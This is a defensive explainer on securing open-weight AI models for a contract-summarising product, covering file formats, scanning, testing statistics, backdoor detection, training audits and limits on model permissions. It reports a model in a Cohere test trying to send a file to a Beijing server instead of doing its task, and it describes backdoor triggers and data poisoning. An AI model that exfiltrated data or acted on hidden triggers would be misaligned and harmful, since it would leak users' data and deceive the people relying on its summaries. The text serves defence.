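A file in ONNX, a format for moving models between software libraries, can carry harmful code in its metadata, but the code runs only if the victim's script reads and executes it. The H5 format can store a function as one of the network's layers. Versions of the Keras library after 2.13 require that function to be in the loading script instead, so an attacker would also have to supply the script. In both cases, the company needs to review any script that comes with the model, even if the model file looks harmless.

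Safetensors avoids these problems by storing the numbers without any functions or network architecture, which the loading software has to supply. The company still relies on that software to read the file correctly, so it should keep the software up to date and run it with few permissions.

If a model is available only in a riskier format, a scanner can help. Hugging Face scans uploaded files and flags those that use unsafe pickle functions. But a scanner can miss code that its rules don't cover, and F5's researchers warn that "repository-level scanning should not be treated as a guarantee of safety". If possible, the company should ask the provider for a safetensors version.

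Pearcy (2025) argues in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* that signed models need scanning too. In the SolarWinds attack, which Pearcy cites, malicious code went unnoticed for months, partly because it had a valid signature. Pearcy writes for HiddenLayer, which sells a model scanner and also helped to develop OMS, but the argument is sound. Scanning also works well with signing because, if the scan report includes the model's digests, the company can apply the result to every later copy without scanning it again.

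Scanning files for code does nothing about backdoors in the weights. To a file scanner, a backdoored safetensors file contains numbers, like any other.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

The obvious way to examine the weights is to run the model. Suppose the company has it summarise 10,000 contracts, checks every summary and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of getting 10,000 clean results is (1 − p)^10,000. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

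```
(1 - p)^10,000 = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/10,000)
p = 0.0003
```

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives nearly the same answer and works for any large number of tests.

Even if testing shows that the failure rate is at most 0.03%, a service that summarises a million contracts a year could still produce up to 300 bad summaries. The limit also applies only to inputs like those tested. If all the test contracts were English leases, the result wouldn't cover German employment contracts.

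A deliberate trigger is the extreme case of an input unlike those tested. If one ordinary contract in a billion contained the trigger by accident, the 10,000 tests would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. But an attacker can send a law firm a contract that contains the trigger, and the model may then fail every time. The average failure rate on ordinary contracts doesn't show how often the model fails on contracts with the trigger.

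By the same arithmetic, small tests prove little. The backdoored Qwen model's 50 correct answers to clean requests are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

Models can also misbehave on rare occasions without any attacker. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, the Canadian AI company Cohere gave Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next a routine security task in October 2026. The model instead tried to send a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing, but failed because the test environment had no internet connection. Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At a rate of exactly one in 100,000, a test of 10,000 actions would have had less than a 10% chance of catching it, and a 95% chance would have required about 300,000 actions. Cohere estimates that a service with 10 million actions a week could see up to 100 attempts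 a week.

The cause is disputed. Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that outside researchers suspected a by-product of training. If Alibaba's practice tasks routinely stored files on its own servers, the model could have learned to do the same. Critics also said that Cohere's follow-up work had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it arose unprompted. An accidental cause seems at least as likely as a deliberate one. The cause makes little difference to an integrator, because a file sent to the wrong server is a leak either way, and a valid signature would cover behaviour learned by accident just as it covers everything else in the weights.

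The company could test the model on contracts from every firm that will use the product, and include unusual layouts, other languages, and passages that look like instructions to the model. It should also repeat some tests with small changes, such as a different party name or date, and look for summaries that change when they shouldn't. These tests raise the chance of finding a trigger, though nobody can calculate by how much.

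### Searching for the trigger

Published backdoor detectors use the model's weights to narrow the search for triggers. In trigger inversion, a program looks for inputs that set off a hidden behaviour, often by making many small changes to an input and keeping those that bring the model closer to that behaviour.

Whether this can always work depends on how the backdoor got there. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of poisoned training examples. For the attack to work, the model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. Kaneko argues that a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same thing. So if a trigger is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails. In experiments on four language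 models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

This result is more encouraging than the one from 2022 but doesn't contradict it. The proof excludes attackers who tamper with the random numbers or write a secret directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024. It also assumes that the defender has examples of triggering inputs, which usually come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigating an attack. The company has none when it downloads version 1.1. If a client later reports a strange summary of a contract, that contract and others like it could help investigators work out the trigger.

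Kaneko used an existing inversion method to label the examples for one family of triggers. These labels were good enough to reconstruct triggers of up to moderate complexity, but more complex triggers needed more and more examples. Triggers that depend on context, like AISLE's, may well be among those that are hard to reconstruct.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) identifies several characteristics of backdoors in open-weight language models and presents them as groundwork for a practical scanner. A company offered such a scanner should ask how many known backdoors it finds, how many clean models it wrongly flags, and which kinds of trigger the tests included. A scanner that finds 95% of backdoors triggered by fixed phrases may still miss every backdoor triggered by writing style.

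Another option is to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes a study by Huang and colleagues that tried this on models that can use software tools, and calls the results "encouraging but incomplete". The method changes the weights, so even if it improves, the company would have to repeat its tests and sign the new version itself.

### Replacing the provider's word with evidence

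If the finished weights reveal so little, it makes sense to look for evidence about how the provider made them.

**Attested hardware.** Intel's proposed Atlas framework would have secure hardware sign a record of each step in a model's life, from training to deployment, and would publish the records in transparency logs. An integrator would then rely on the hardware maker for the claim that a particular program and dataset produced the weights. Large models train on GPUs, so the protection must cover them too, which on Intel's hardware depends on the planned TDX Connect. The integrator would also have to trust the hardware's design and the people who chose the program and the data.

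Repeating the training exactly avoids the need to trust the hardware maker, but it slows training. Donaghy, Xia and their colleagues tested it only on models of up to 1.6 billion weights for training from scratch and 14 billion for fine-tuning. It also requires access to the training data, which few providers of large models publish.

A cryptographic proof like the one Akgül and colleagues propose for fine-tuning would keep the training data private. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and training a foundation model is a much bigger job than fine-tuning one.

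The 2022 result also complicates all three approaches, because it shows that a trainer can hide a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. Evidence that the right program ran on the right data is therefore not enough, and the random numbers need a trustworthy source too. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply them, that the trainer could prove it drew them properly, or that several servers could generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest. The last option probably suits a foundation model best, since it has many customers.

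A bigger limitation is that verified training was designed for customers who choose the algorithm and data themselves and rent only the computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues say that the problem is considerably harder when the provider also contributes the expertise. An integrator who downloads a foundation model is in this position. Proof that the provider followed its own training procedure doesn't show that the procedure was harmless. A model whose training data included 250 poisoned documents would pass all of these checks, because the provider did train on that data.

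Someone independent has to examine the training recipe and data. An auditor with access to the provider's systems can interview staff, review who could change the weights, and compare the digest of the final checkpoint with that of the signed release. An audit provides good evidence about the period before signing, and doesn't get harder as the model gets bigger.

Auditing the data gets harder as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues' largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. If its clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens each, there were roughly 155 million documents, of which 250 were poisoned. An auditor who read 100,000 documents at random would have about a 15% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to read nearly 1.9 million, and would still have to recognise the poisoned document. Software can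 read every document, but somebody has to know what it should look for.

The company should also find out who paid the auditor, what the auditor could see, and which digests the report covers. For now, an audit is probably the most realistic of the four for a large model, because the others require providers to change how they train.

### Limiting what the model can do

Since none of this evidence can rule out a backdoor, the company should design its product so that a misbehaving model does little damage. The theft of credentials through Codex CLI required a model that could run commands, credentials within its reach and a connection to an outside server, so removing any one of these would have prevented it. Cohere's isolated test environment stopped the upload to Beijing, although Cohere said the request could have got through from a developer's laptop.

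A model that summarises contracts needs very few permissions:

- It receives one contract at a time, in a new session, so a trigger in one client's document can't affect another client's summary.
- It has no internet access and can't run commands or open files.
- It has no passwords or access keys, and can't reach the systems that store them.
- It returns plain text, which the product displays without following any links or instructions in it.

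If the company later lets the model send emails or search a client's files, it should allow only specific actions and have a person approve any that would be hard to undo. Help Net Security reports that the joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA recommends controls a company can update quickly, such as input and output filters, rate limits, and human oversight. New attacks may spread faster than a provider can retrain and redistribute its weights. The guidance also advises companies to keep watching for new vulnerabilities and for changes in the repositories that distribute their models.

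Isolating the model doesn't protect the summary it writes. Even without tools or internet access, a backdoored model could leave out a clause on unlimited liability whenever a certain company is a party to the contract. The product can require the model to quote the contract for every point it makes, and ordinary software can check that each quotation is genuine. This check catches invented clauses but not missing ones. The company could look for missing clauses by having a second model list the important ones and comparing the two results. The second model should come from a different provider and have different parent models, because two descendants of the same model may share a backdoor. A lawyer should still read the clauses on which the client's decision depends.

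The company should also record the model's digest with every summary. If someone discovers a backdoor in version 1.1 a year later, the company can look up which contracts that version summarised and tell the law firms which ones to reread.
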